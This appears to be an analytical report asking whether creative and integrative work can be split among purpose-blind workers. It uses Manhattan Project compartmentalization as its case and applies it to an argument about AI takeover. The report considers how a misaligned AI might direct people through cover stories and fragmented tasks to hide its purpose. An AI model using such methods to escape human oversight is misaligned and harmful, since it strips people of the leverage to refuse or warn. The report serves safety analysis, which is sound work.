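# Whether Creative, Integrative Work Can Be Divided into Purpose-Blind Pieces

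## The question and the terms it needs

When a large job is divided among many people, each usually knows little about the parts the others are doing. On a secret project, the employer may deliberately keep most workers from learning its purpose. Much routine work is done this way without trouble, but it is less clear that creative work, or work whose parts depend heavily on one another, can be. The question matters in AI safety because one argument about how an AI might seize power, and what might stop it, depends on the answer.

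A machinist can make a steel bracket from an engineering drawing without knowing where the bracket will be used. The drawing gives each dimension with a tolerance, which is the total amount that dimension may vary in the finished part. If the position of a hole has a tolerance of 0.020 inches, for example, the hole can be up to 0.010 inches to either side of its nominal position. By convention, a drawing should allow only one reading and leave the manufacturing method to the shop, so the machinist does need to know a lot about steel and cutting tools. An inspector with the same drawing and some gauges can decide whether the part is good, also without knowing where it will be used.

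The designer had to find out how much load the bracket would carry and for how long, what would bolt onto it, and whether its failure would bring down a shelf or an aircraft. A client could supply some of these answers as numbers, but a list of requirements covers only the questions its writer thought of, and design work tends to raise new ones, such as whether the bracket could be plastic or whether a lip on the neighbouring part would make it unnecessary. The machinist can work without knowing the bracket's purpose partly because the designer has already used it to make decisions like these, which determined the tolerances on the drawing. The hole has a tight tolerance, for example, because the designer knew what had to fit through it.

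### Purpose-blind and context-free work

Work is *purpose-blind* if the person doing it does not know what the finished whole is for. It is *context-free* if the person sees only the subtask and its inputs. Work can be either one without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because the machinist's job can be both.

One wartime calculation came close to giving a worker the technical context without the final use. In October 1943 William Farquharson, the British Admiralty's superintendent of tides, needed hourly tide heights for the Normandy beaches where the Allies planned to land the following year. He turned to Arthur Doodson in Liverpool, then the world's leading authority on tide prediction, but security rules barred him from telling Doodson the place. *The tide predictions for D-Day* (Parker, 2011) explains that the standard method treats the tide as a sum of cosine curves, one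 for each of the frequencies at which the Moon and Sun drive the sea. Each curve needs two numbers, one for its height and one for its timing. Farquharson sent eleven such pairs for a location he called "Position Z", asked for four months of predictions starting on 1 April 1944, and warned that he had inferred the numbers from very little data. Doodson therefore had the method, the inputs and a frank warning about their weakness when he set the numbers on his tide-predicting machines and ran them.

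The Admiralty's Hydrographic Office adjusted Doodson's results for each landing beach, and they proved quite accurate on D-Day, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2019). But two details complicate the case. First, the method needs no understanding of how water moves along a particular coast, so the calculation is much the same for any beach in the world. Farquharson, who knew the secret, did the part that took judgment about this coast, which was inferring the eleven pairs from scraps of measurement. Second, Doodson admitted years later that he had guessed Normandy from the numbers, so strictly he was not purpose-blind, or not for long. The term describes what a worker knows, including anything they work out for themselves.

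The opposite case, work that is context-free but not purpose-blind, is more ordinary. A translator receives one page from the middle of a leaflet for patients starting a new medicine. The translator knows exactly what the leaflet is for and why mistakes would be serious, but cannot know which word a colleague chose for "dose" on the page before, or whether an earlier paragraph has already explained a warning that looks abrupt on its own. Telling the translator more about the patients would not reveal which word the colleague chose.

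Some current AI systems create context-free work on purpose. *Decomposition* means splitting a task into subtasks whose results are later combined. One prompt in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) instructs a language model to act as a manager and break a problem into independent pieces for its workers. It tells the manager to include all the necessary data and instructions in each piece, because the workers will see neither the original problem nor one another's pieces. It also requires that the combined solutions be enough to solve the original problem. If a piece is still too complex, a worker may split it again. The manager here is an *integrator*, the person or system that understands the whole task, divides the work and combines the results. *Factored cognition* is the broader hypothesis that complex reasoning can be done as many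 small, mostly independent subtasks.

Organisations with secrets have usually aimed for *compartmentalization*, a security rule that gives each person only the information their own job requires. This differs slightly from dividing work into purpose-blind pieces, because how much people know about the purpose depends on what their jobs require. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, relaxed the rule for its scientists at Los Alamos.

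A worker can also believe a *cover story*, a purpose that is coherent but false. Suppose a company tells an engineer that a pump is for irrigating fields when it is really for a chemical plant. The engineer is purpose-blind by the definition above, but will behave differently from an engineer who was told nothing. Someone who knows that they lack the purpose can ask about it, or at least leave a margin for surprises. The deceived engineer will reason from the false purpose and make sensible decisions wherever irrigation and chemical processing call for the same pump. Where the requirements differ, such as in the choice of seals, the engineer will make mistakes with confidence.

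### Creative and integrative work

In this report, work is *creative* to the extent that nobody knows in advance what form a good answer will take. This meaning has little to do with art or talent. Writing a cartoon caption is an example. An editor can recognise a funny caption but could not have specified it beforehand, because a specification that precise would already contain the joke. The caption can also change without requiring changes elsewhere in the magazine.

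Work is *integrative* when its parts constrain one another, so that someone must judge them together. A school timetable is integrative but hardly creative, because everyone knows what a good one looks like: each class gets its hours, no teacher is in two rooms at once, and the laboratory is free when chemistry needs it. It is integrative because moving one lesson pushes out another, which pushes out a third. If five people each scheduled one day without seeing the other four, the week could be unusable even if no single day had a flaw, because one class might get six hours of French and another none.

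Designing a house for an awkward plot is both integrative and creative. The position of the staircase determines which rooms get the morning light, where the pipes can run and how much the roof costs. The family may not know what they want until they see a sketch. The bracket designer has a milder version of the same problem. Both properties come in degrees and can vary within a single job. Once the architect has fixed the plan, for example, drawing up the window schedule is close to clerical.

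### Why an AI might need people during a takeover

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The harm people most fear from such systems is often called loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition covers more than takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates cases in which people passively cede control from cases in which AI systems actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow version, possibly without any plan behind it, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking and people lose their influence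 over the economy, culture and the state. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. Such an AI has a purpose to hide from the people who work for it, and the argument below concerns only this case.

Such an AI would still depend on people to maintain its chips, buildings and electricity supply. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposes a milestone for the end of this dependence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, etch chips and build data centres. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts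 the chance of that happening within twenty years below 10%, and his median guess is fifty years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee did not object. Cotra also allows that AI systems might take over, and stay in control, while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

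Some of this labour resembles the machinist's. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI directs their every movement. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots can cheaply do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. A mild version of this already exists. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a website with more than 11,000 job advertisements where AI agents hire people for errands. One advertisement offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, a job a person can do without knowing why anyone wants the number.

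Other labour looks harder to direct through an earpiece. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that AI companies will have good commercial reasons to train systems on that knowledge, and that a generally capable AI could also learn by trial and error. They disagree about how long people will be needed. Their disagreement doesn't settle how much of the needed work is creative or integrative, since knowing the right setting for a particular machine may be neither.

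### Leverage

*Dependence-based leverage* is the power people hold over an AI because it still needs labour that they can withhold. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, takes the general notion from biology, where one species can keep another from exploiting it by withholding something the other needs. Mohseni distinguishes this dependence from another source of human leverage, the losses people can impose on an AI if cooperation breaks down.

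In a simple model of dependence, humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. As long as the human share is enough to sustain human labour and institutions, the AI is fully productive, so its output is proportional to 1 − *x*. Without human help the AI could keep everything, but its productivity would fall to a fraction *θ*, which measures its independence from people. An AI that cares nothing for humans therefore gains from cooperating only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, that is, if humans get less than 1 − *θ*. To keep human labour, the AI would give up anything less than 70% of the resources at *θ* = 0.3, less than 5% at *θ* = 0.95, and nothing at *θ* = 1. The AI's capability multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so it matters only through *θ*, which Mohseni assumes will rise as AI improves.

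In Mohseni's basic model, humanity is a single bargaining party. Actual labour comes from millions of separate people, who cannot withhold work from a takeover unless they have some idea that one is happening. Someone whose work the AI cannot replace has leverage in theory, but no reason to use it if they think they are doing an ordinary job. It therefore matters whether purpose-blind workers can do the work an AI would need.

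### The argument

The argument that such an AI could not hide its purpose has five premises:

1. At some stage the AI needs human labour that it cannot replace.
2. Some of that labour is creative or integrative.
3. Such labour goes badly when the people doing it lack the overall picture.
4. Giving them the overall picture discloses the purpose.
5. People who learn the purpose refuse, warn others or obstruct.

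The conclusion is that the AI must do without the labour or expose itself.

Premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on what "overall picture" means. If it means the surrounding technical work, then premise 3 is about work done without context, and premise 4 adds that nobody can supply the context without giving away the purpose. Position Z bears on that last claim in both directions, since Farquharson withheld the purpose but Doodson inferred it anyway. If the overall picture includes the final use by definition, premise 4 is trivially true. Premise 3 then makes a much stronger claim, because it implies that people do such work badly even when they can see all the work around them and lack only the reason for it. A cover story also challenges the link between having the overall picture and knowing the purpose, since it gives workers a picture that is complete enough to work from but discloses nothing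 true.

"Badly" in premise 3 is also a matter of degree. An AI with plenty of time and many workers might accept slow or mediocre results that would ruin a human employer, and it could integrate the pieces itself, so no person would have to understand the whole project. Premise 5 depends on how many people are involved. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced or willing helpers becomes a serious possibility. But a single worker who understands the plan and can convince others that it is real may be enough to expose it.

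## Secrecy and sharing in the Manhattan Project

Leslie Groves, an officer in the US Army Corps of Engineers, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", by which he meant that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the regulations that followed. As far as possible, employees were to work in small teams, each on its own phase of the job, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work.

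The civilian committees that ran uranium research before the Army took over had compartmentalized it mainly in laboratories. The Army extended compartmentalization to almost everything. It broke up the blueprints for the production plants and distributed the parts so that no one person could learn much about the whole. Equipment suppliers had to make the parts of an item in one place and assemble them in another. When the plants were ready to start, their managers divided the orders for raw materials among several suppliers, because a firm that saw the full order might have worked out what it was for.

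The same worry affected ordinary transactions. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, bought most of its supplies through an office in Los Angeles. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, explains that anyone who saw what the laboratory ordered, and in what amounts, might have inferred what it was making and how far it had got. Its scientists could not keep accounts at the local bank, because the bank would then have had a list of them.

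Most plant workers knew only about activity at their own site, and they generally did not know exactly what their building produced. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common form. Officials gave workers there a cover story about the process and its product, and told them that the story was only meant to help them do their jobs. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon.

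These people ran plants that made enough material for the bombs, so purpose-blind labour can contribute a great deal to a large and novel undertaking. But they were much like the machinist with the drawing, because the Army could break up a blueprint only after its designers had finished it. Two episodes, one in a punched-card calculating group at Los Alamos and one involving safety at Oak Ridge, suggest that some workers would have done better if they had known more.

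Keeping so many people ignorant also took a lot of work by those who knew more. The project had eleven branch intelligence offices, and its censors eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that security officers still had to open more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. Most of the leaks they uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance.

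### What Los Alamos relaxed

In 1942 a loose organisation of nine universities and institutes was responsible for the physics of the bomb itself. Hawkins and his co-authors report that by October the lack of a single site was seriously hampering even the early work of specifying what the bomb required, and it was clear that the engineering would be impossible without one. This is evidence against dispersal, which is not quite the same as secrecy, but a scattered group under strict security faces the difficulties of both.

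Hawkins and colleagues also explain why free communication seemed indispensable at the new laboratory. Scientists had explored its field of research only in outline. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems together, many of which nobody could foresee until the work was well under way. The bomb also had to be ready for production by the time the plants had made enough material for it.

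Many of the scientists had done other war research under compartmentalization and strongly opposed it, but the military authorities would not give up secrecy. The two sides agreed to allow free discussion inside the laboratory in return for unusually severe restrictions around it, which was one reason for choosing an isolated mesa as the site. Until autumn 1944 the scientists could not travel beyond the local area except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency, and from December 1943 censors read their mail.

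The need to recruit scientists may have influenced information sharing as much as the nature of the work did. Groves first planned a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he backed down because many of the people whom the laboratory's director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to hire objected strongly. Oppenheimer warned a planning meeting in March 1943 that if the scientists mishandled secrecy, the authorities would clamp down so hard that many scientists would leave, according to meeting notes that Los Alamos National Laboratory published for its fortieth anniversary. The physicists had leverage because the Army could not easily replace them, and they used some of it to get information. The fact that they got it is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that the design work required it.

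Oppenheimer set out the internal rules in a memorandum of 21 June 1943, which Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange most of the scientists wanted and Groves's compartmentalization. People could have access to written material if it would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily. The second ground is sensible, since it is hard to guard a fact without knowing why it matters. A group leader could release particular pieces of information, and a division leader could give any properly cleared person general access by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of who could see which secret documents. There were no such rules for conversation, though Oppenheimer urged everyone to think before speaking.

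The most contentious arrangement was a weekly colloquium. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it was the hardest channel of communication to justify on narrowly technical grounds and seemed the greatest security risk. It gave regular attendees a fairly complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress, as it was meant to. Speakers could usually avoid matters of great military value but little scientific interest, and they sometimes left out the numbers.

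Groves complained that people at the colloquium talked too much about the Manhattan Project as a whole. Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding other employees, such as technicians. The laboratory defined staff as people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, assuming they could contribute to a general discussion or learn from it. In practice, admission depended on badge color. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) explains that holders of white badges could attend Oppenheimer's talks on the project's progress, while construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue and learned only what they needed to know.

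So Oppenheimer did not defend the colloquium as something the design depended on. Hawkins and colleagues also thought it served less to inform people than to maintain a sense of common effort and responsibility. Most technical information travelled through group and division meetings, written reports and informal discussion. The colloquium is the best-known example of openness at Los Alamos, but these other channels, through which someone with a problem could find a colleague who knew the answer, are probably better evidence of what designers need.

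Los Alamos remained most cautious about work that combined all the pieces in writing. Its patent office had to compile every group's results in language that anyone with a general scientific background could follow. The director and the security officer let only a few people work there, even as clerks, and for some time the patent officer had no assistants.

The openness also helped at least two spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design of the bomb. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, independently supplied material on implosion that confirmed and supplemented what Fuchs had sent. Groves's security forces read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). Tighter compartments might have limited what either man could take, although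 they had not kept Soviet agents from getting information out of laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago. The argument about AI takeover assumes that people who learn the purpose will refuse, obstruct or warn others. Fuchs and Hall did inform others, but their employer did not notice and the work went on as before.

### Where the sharing stopped

Groves accepted free discussion within Los Alamos, but he still treated the laboratory as one compartment of a larger project. He forbade people there to discuss engineering details from Oak Ridge or from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists had built the first nuclear reactor. He also forbade them to discuss production schedules, although the Department of Energy calls this information vital to Los Alamos.

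In June 1943 he met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, to decide what their laboratories could tell each other. The basic test was whether information would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos". Read literally, this excludes a fact that would save one laboratory a month but make no difference to the other. The agreement allowed the laboratories to share chemical, metallurgical and some nuclear properties of the materials, and to discuss when small experimental samples would be available. It prohibited exchanges about the design or operation of production reactors, about weapon design, and about how the schedule for producing material in quantity compared with when it would be needed. Only three people at Los Alamos could know the estimates for large quantities.

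The agreement also listed who could take part. They could use formal reports, secret correspondence or visits, but for the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules might be more restrictive than the work warranted.

The schedules caused the most trouble. The estimates that reached Los Alamos that summer were vague, incomplete and contradictory. The laboratory's Governing Board (Oppenheimer, the division leaders and a few administrators) said that it could not plan research from them and that "this kind of blind operation" would certainly cause unnecessary delay.

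John Manley, a physicist who had helped to plan the laboratory, sent Groves a list of questions for Oak Ridge, which he said was incomplete, and explained why two of them mattered. Several experiments were competing for each small delivery of plutonium, one of the two possible bomb materials, and nobody could allocate it properly without knowing when more would come and how much. The laboratory also wanted some polonium, another radioactive element. If making polonium would reduce plutonium production, the laboratory needed to know the production details of both to decide how much to request.

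Oppenheimer got permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants in November 1943, and the problem eased somewhat once material began to arrive the following spring. Hawkins and colleagues record the Board's prediction of delay but do not say how much time, if any, the laboratory lost. Manley's examples are still persuasive, because each involves a decision that nobody, however able, can make well knowing only one side's work.

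A committee that Groves appointed to review the laboratory had found another gap in May 1943. Los Alamos had learned "somewhat by accident" about uranium hydride, a compound that looked promising as a bomb material, and the committee recommended more systematic liaison with the rest of the project. Further measurements showed that the hydride would not make the efficient weapon people had hoped for, and after the spring of 1944 it had only low priority. Hawkins and colleagues think that the laboratory learned some useful physics from it, but Los Alamos might have finished no later if it had never heard of the compound. Barriers to sharing can hide bad ideas as well as good ones, though people who complain about the barriers naturally remember the good ones.

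Edward Condon, a prominent physicist from the Westinghouse company, came to help Oppenheimer run the laboratory and left in May 1943 after about a month. He wrote that the security policy depressed him morbidly and amounted to attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He resigned before the June memorandum and the Chicago agreement, so he was not responding to either. Hawkins and colleagues add that he had never fully decided to stay. He thought he could contribute more to the war effort at Westinghouse. Condon is an example of a skilled person who supported the project's purpose but left because of restrictions on information.

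Condon, Manley and the members of the Governing Board all knew that they were helping to build an atomic bomb, but they complained about how little they could learn of the work around them. Their experience therefore supports the claim that integrative work suffers when people lack its technical context. We can learn very little from it about people who have the context but don't know the purpose.

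### From the gun to implosion

In the summer of 1944 the laboratory had to change its main line of work. Until then it had concentrated on a gun that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another, bringing together enough to explode. The gun had the advantage of accelerating large masses by a known method. The alternative, implosion, used high explosive around a sphere of nuclear material to compress it from every side at once. Seth Neddermeyer gave the first serious theoretical analysis of implosion at a meeting on ordnance in April 1943, when almost no one else thought it was the better method. The laboratory kept working on implosion as a backup.

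The fallback was necessary because some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the pieces have come fully together, which wastes most of the material. The Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* attributes the gun's failure as a design for plutonium, and hence the reorganisation of Los Alamos that August, to the rate of spontaneous fission.

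Someone had to combine findings from across the laboratory to see that the plutonium gun would not work. The Experimental Physics Division measured how often plutonium atoms split spontaneously. The theorists could predict how a premature neutron would affect the explosion, and the Ordnance Division knew how fast a gun could bring the pieces together. The chemists had been trying to reduce impurities to a few parts per million, because plutonium's radioactivity makes light elements give off neutrons too. They could explain that purification would not remove neutrons that came from the plutonium itself. Checking for mistakes within each division would not have revealed the problem.

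Combining the four findings did not require many people, so this is a weaker argument for openness than it looks. The Governing Board regularly heard the latest nuclear measurements and calculations and used them to set specifications for ordnance and chemistry. When ordnance data came back, the Board set requirements for the metallurgists. Even after it had grown, it had only about ten members. One well-informed person who received the four findings from groups that had never met could probably have reached the same conclusion. To abandon the gun, the laboratory needed someone who received good reports and could combine them, and a fairly compartmentalized organisation can have such a person.

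The work on implosion was harder to organise this way. The explosive had to detonate simultaneously over the whole surface of the sphere, and the behaviour of solid matter under such conditions was far beyond laboratory experience. Most of the staff were nuclear physicists who knew little about fluid flow, and they tended to treat the problem too formally and mathematically. Apart from the mathematician John von Neumann's contributions, most of the simple physical understanding came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British scientist.

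Taylor's most important general contribution was the principle that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the surface between them is unstable. Hawkins and colleagues say that this principle mattered for the theory of jets, the interpretation of experiments with explosives, the design of both the bomb and the device that started its chain reaction, and predictions about the nuclear explosion. Several different groups did this work. Under a strict need-to-know rule, a security officer would have had to decide in advance which groups needed to hear about unstable surfaces, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done that before Taylor explained why they mattered.

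The physicists at Los Alamos were free to ask basic questions, but when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr began to visit in December 1943, he found that the pressure of many small problems had drawn them away from doing so. They had neglected the fission process itself, for example, which made reliable predictions difficult. It took a newcomer with no other work there to raise these questions, and Bohr's interest led to new theory and experiments that cleared up many of them.

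The August reorganisation spread implosion work across the laboratory. One group in the Ordnance Division had begun the experiments. After the reorganisation, George Kistiakowsky led a division for explosives, and Robert Bacher, who had run Experimental Physics, led another called Weapon Physics. Bacher's groups studied implosions by several methods, including X-rays, magnetism and electrical measurements. Edwin McMillan, who had been deputy in charge of the gun programme, took over the magnetic method. Bruno Rossi and Darol Froman, who had led the groups for detectors and electronics, took over two other methods. The laboratory successfully tested the plutonium bomb in July 1945, eleven months after the reorganisation.

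The open regime plausibly helped here, since someone who has heard about a problem for a year can start work on it sooner than someone who learns of it on the day of the transfer. But the laboratory also had ample money, high priority and an extraordinary staff, and historians cannot separate these influences using the surviving accounts. Hawkins and colleagues give much of the credit to unity of purpose and to Oppenheimer for fostering it. David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, knew the system well but was hardly a neutral judge of it, having worked for Oppenheimer as an administrator and looked after security for the laboratory.

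The reorganised laboratory was still highly divided, with dozens of groups, each with its own leader and task. The scientists had objected to working on their pieces without being able to ask about the others, not to dividing the work.

### Szilard's eighteen months

The largest specific loss attributed to compartmentalization dates from before Los Alamos existed. In 1940 two groups at Columbia University were working on uranium. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were studying fission and hoped to produce a chain reaction in natural uranium. Harold Urey was studying how to separate its isotopes, the slightly different forms of the element. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction far more readily than the rest.

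On 28 February 1944 Szilard drafted *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a long memorandum to prepare for talking to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. Szilard (1944) says that from autumn 1940 the groups working on fission and isotope separation could no longer exchange views freely, and that contact between them became inadequate. As a result, he and Fermi did not realise that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb of small weight, even though they had done the relevant nuclear measurements. Szilard thought the US government might never have known this if the British had not pointed it out in mid-1941. A handful of British physicists had seen the connection because they were free to discuss fission and isotope separation together.

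After the war, Szilard told a congressional committee, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." He said no one had put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

This barrier went up about two years before Groves was appointed, so he was not responsible for it. In June 1940 the uranium work came under a new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, whose regulations required strict compartmentalization. That fits Szilard's date well. Bush, whom Szilard hoped to persuade, chaired the committee.

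Other dates fit his account less well. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the crucial British estimate in March 1940, months before the restrictions at Columbia. The Columbia groups could still talk to each other then, but they had not seen the possibility. The restrictions therefore cannot explain why the British saw it first. At most, they explain why the Americans did not catch up on their own during the following year.

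A loss of eighteen months is also hard to reconcile with the dates. About nine months passed between autumn 1940 and the middle of 1941, when the British told the Americans. If the loss continued until January 1942, when Szilard says the research finally had enough money, it was about fifteen months. A longer loss would require that free discussion had produced the idea almost at once and that the government had acted on it immediately. But according to the same memorandum, financial support was inadequate from October 1939 to December 1941. Lack of money could account for much of the delay that Szilard later blamed on the compartments.

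Szilard was also an aggrieved party, and compartmentalization was only one of his complaints about how administrators treated scientists. He objected to the choice of contractors and to the power of the chemical company du Pont, and he was unhappy that his own proposal for cooling reactors with bismuth had received no support. Some of his forecasts were too pessimistic. He gave the water-cooled reactors under construction at Hanford, Washington, hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable period, but they went on to make the plutonium for the 1945 test. He also doubted that the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge had a better than even chance of working, but it did work. On another occasion he said that compartmentalization was not very successful because significant matters "gradually leak through anyway", which is difficult to reconcile with a loss of a year and a half.

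Szilard's general argument is better than his arithmetic. He thought that the existing methods of separating isotopes were clumsy, and that the project would probably have had better ones by 1944 if more of its scientists had known enough to try to invent them. Since no one could tell beforehand who would have the idea, he argued, the only safe course was to give the basic facts to a large enough group. Taylor's boundary principle faces a related difficulty, because an employer cannot foresee everyone who will need an insight any more than he can foresee who will supply it.

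Szilard admitted that he could not name the inventions that secrecy had prevented. He suggested either lifting the restrictions and watching for new methods, or waiting to see whether Germany had produced large quantities of the isotope by some vastly superior process. The restrictions stayed in place, and Germany had not produced such quantities. The British case is therefore his best evidence. It is good evidence that the insight came easily to people who thought about fission and separation together, but much weaker evidence about how long the restrictions at Columbia delayed anyone.

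### Groves's reply and Franck's price

Groves believed that his rule had greatly improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting", and he did not accept that it sacrificed speed for security. In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy the scientists' curiosity or add to their knowledge.

This is a reasonable claim about a plant whose engineers have already decided how it will run, but it is less convincing for research in which nobody yet knows which knowledge will be useful. Groves was responsible for the whole project, however, and Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that he understood the scientists' work to be crucial but only one of many critical components. A rule that slowed the physicists a little could still have been worth having if it kept construction, procurement and tens of thousands of workers on course. Like Szilard,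 Groves was defending his own record and offered no measurement.

British scientists and officials who visited in late 1942 thought compartmentalization was already making work inefficient, and were surprised to hear that Groves planned more of it. They also had their own reason to object, because the Americans were using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them. That December, Compton made the more modest proposal of having more "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization", which would have given the project more integrators without telling everyone everything. The later rule admitting staff but not technicians to the colloquium was a generous version of the same idea.

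The physicist James Franck, who had held senior posts in the Chicago project and disliked the restrictions, said at a conference in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and had to be. He also said that secrecy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and manpower and in lost time. Franck's judgment deserves some weight because he conceded the Army's main point, but he did not say how large these losses were.

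Nobody could have calculated with much confidence how secrecy affected the Manhattan Project's work. Most plant workers did not know the project's purpose and the designers at Los Alamos did, but the two groups did different work, so their success cannot show how either would have done under the other's rules. There was no second Los Alamos with the same staff and budget and a strict need-to-know rule. The project also never tried giving designers all the technical context they wanted while withholding only the purpose, which is the arrangement that would matter most to an AI with something to hide. At Los Alamos, the people who knew most about the surrounding work also knew that they were making a bomb, and at Oak Ridge most workers knew about neither the surrounding work nor the bomb.

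## What workers gain from knowing what their work is for

Knowing what a job is for can make people care more about it and give them information they need to do it well. A pharmacist who knows that a medicine is for a newborn will probably measure it with extra care, and may also notice that the prescription gives an adult's dose. People use this kind of information to catch mistakes, decide what to do first and find better methods.

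An employer with something to hide can motivate people with a lie as well as with the truth. The pharmacist would take just as much care over medicine for a newborn who did not exist. But a cover story, like the one about the irrigation pump, gives people useful information only where it agrees with the true purpose.

Los Alamos kept many of the people who did its calculations ignorant of what they were for, and later told some of them.

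### The hand-computing room

In the early 1940s a "computer" was usually a person. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes the group of computers that Los Alamos set up in 1943 to do arithmetic for its physicists. The group began with about a dozen volunteers, many of them scientists' wives, and grew to 25 people. They worked four-hour shifts on noisy desk calculators, five or six people at a time.

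Mary Frankel, the group's first supervisor, broke each physicist's problem into written steps. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, illustrates this with the formula c = (a + b)/2, which estimates a missing entry in a table as the midpoint of the entries on either side. The calculating sheet had a row each for *a* and *b*, with a note of where to find the value and a space to write it. The next row was for *a* + *b*, and the last was for that sum divided by 2. If *a* was 6.2 and *b* was 6.8, the human computer wrote 13.0 and then 6.5. Every operation needed this much detail, and several people might share a complicated operation.

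The laboratory used this formula to fill in tables of how materials behave under pressure, but the arithmetic would be the same for wheat prices. Someone who knows that *c* should lie between *a* and *b* will notice that 65 is wrong, while someone who only follows the rows may not. Noticing the error takes knowledge of the procedure, which a worker can have without knowing that the tables are for a bomb.

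Other people supplied the judgment that the computers could not. Their instructions specified how many decimal digits to keep, since too few would make the answer useless and too many would waste time. Whoever chose that number had to know how the physicists would use the result. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) reports that people often duplicated each other's calculations and compared results at intermediate points to catch mistakes.

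In March 1944 the group tried a more extreme division of labour. The laboratory had ordered punched-card machines from IBM to simulate implosion, and the physicists wanted to test the procedure before the machines arrived. Each woman did a single operation, such as multiplying or cubing, on whatever number reached her, then passed the result on an index card to the next woman. Richard Feynman, a young physicist who helped with the test, recalled decades later in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* that this was much faster than having each person do every step, and about as fast as the machines were supposed to be. When the machines came, he arranged a race, and the women kept up for about two days, until they got tired.

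This work was purpose-blind, or nearly so, and it succeeded on a problem that was new to everyone. Some of the human computers were married to the laboratory's physicists and probably knew more than the laboratory had told them. Geoffrey Chew, who did calculations for the mathematician John von Neumann, is a clearer case. *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) reports that Chew punched keys and drew curves from the results without understanding what the equations were for.

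The group did struggle in late 1943, when the physicists wanted to know how neutrons would spread through the odd shapes inside a gun-type bomb. But Lewis explains that it took the physicists until the following summer to put the problem in a form the group could process quickly. The group could do only calculations that someone else had broken into steps, and telling its members about the bomb would not have produced those steps any sooner.

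### The punched-card group

The IBM machines arrived in April 1944. They could add, multiply, sort and copy numbers that operators had punched into cards. To simulate an implosion, the operators ran a deck of cards through about a dozen steps on the machines to advance the calculation by one small interval of time, then repeated the cycle. They wired the machines from diagrams, carried the cards between them and checked for errors. When the simulated shock wave reached the boundary between two materials, the calculation became too complex for the machines, so the human computers upstairs took over until the wave was back in uniform material.

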